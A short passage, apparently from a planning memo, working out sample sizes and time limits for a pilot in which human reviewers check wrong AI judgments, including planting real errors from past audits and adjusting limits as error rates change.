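To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 48% versus 67%, the pilot needs about 100 reviews of wrong AI judgments at each limit. That means nearly 700 reviews per limit if 15% of the judgments are wrong, and about 5,000 if 2% are. Planting errors would make the pilot much shorter, but the limits will be wrong if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. A compromise is to plant real errors collected from past audits.

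Reviewers should know why some items have longer time limits, so that they don't take a long limit as a sign that the AI is bad at everything. The limits will need adjusting when a new model changes the error rates or when reviewers become more practised. Assigning random limits to a small share of ordinary items would show when they need adjusting, without a second pilot.
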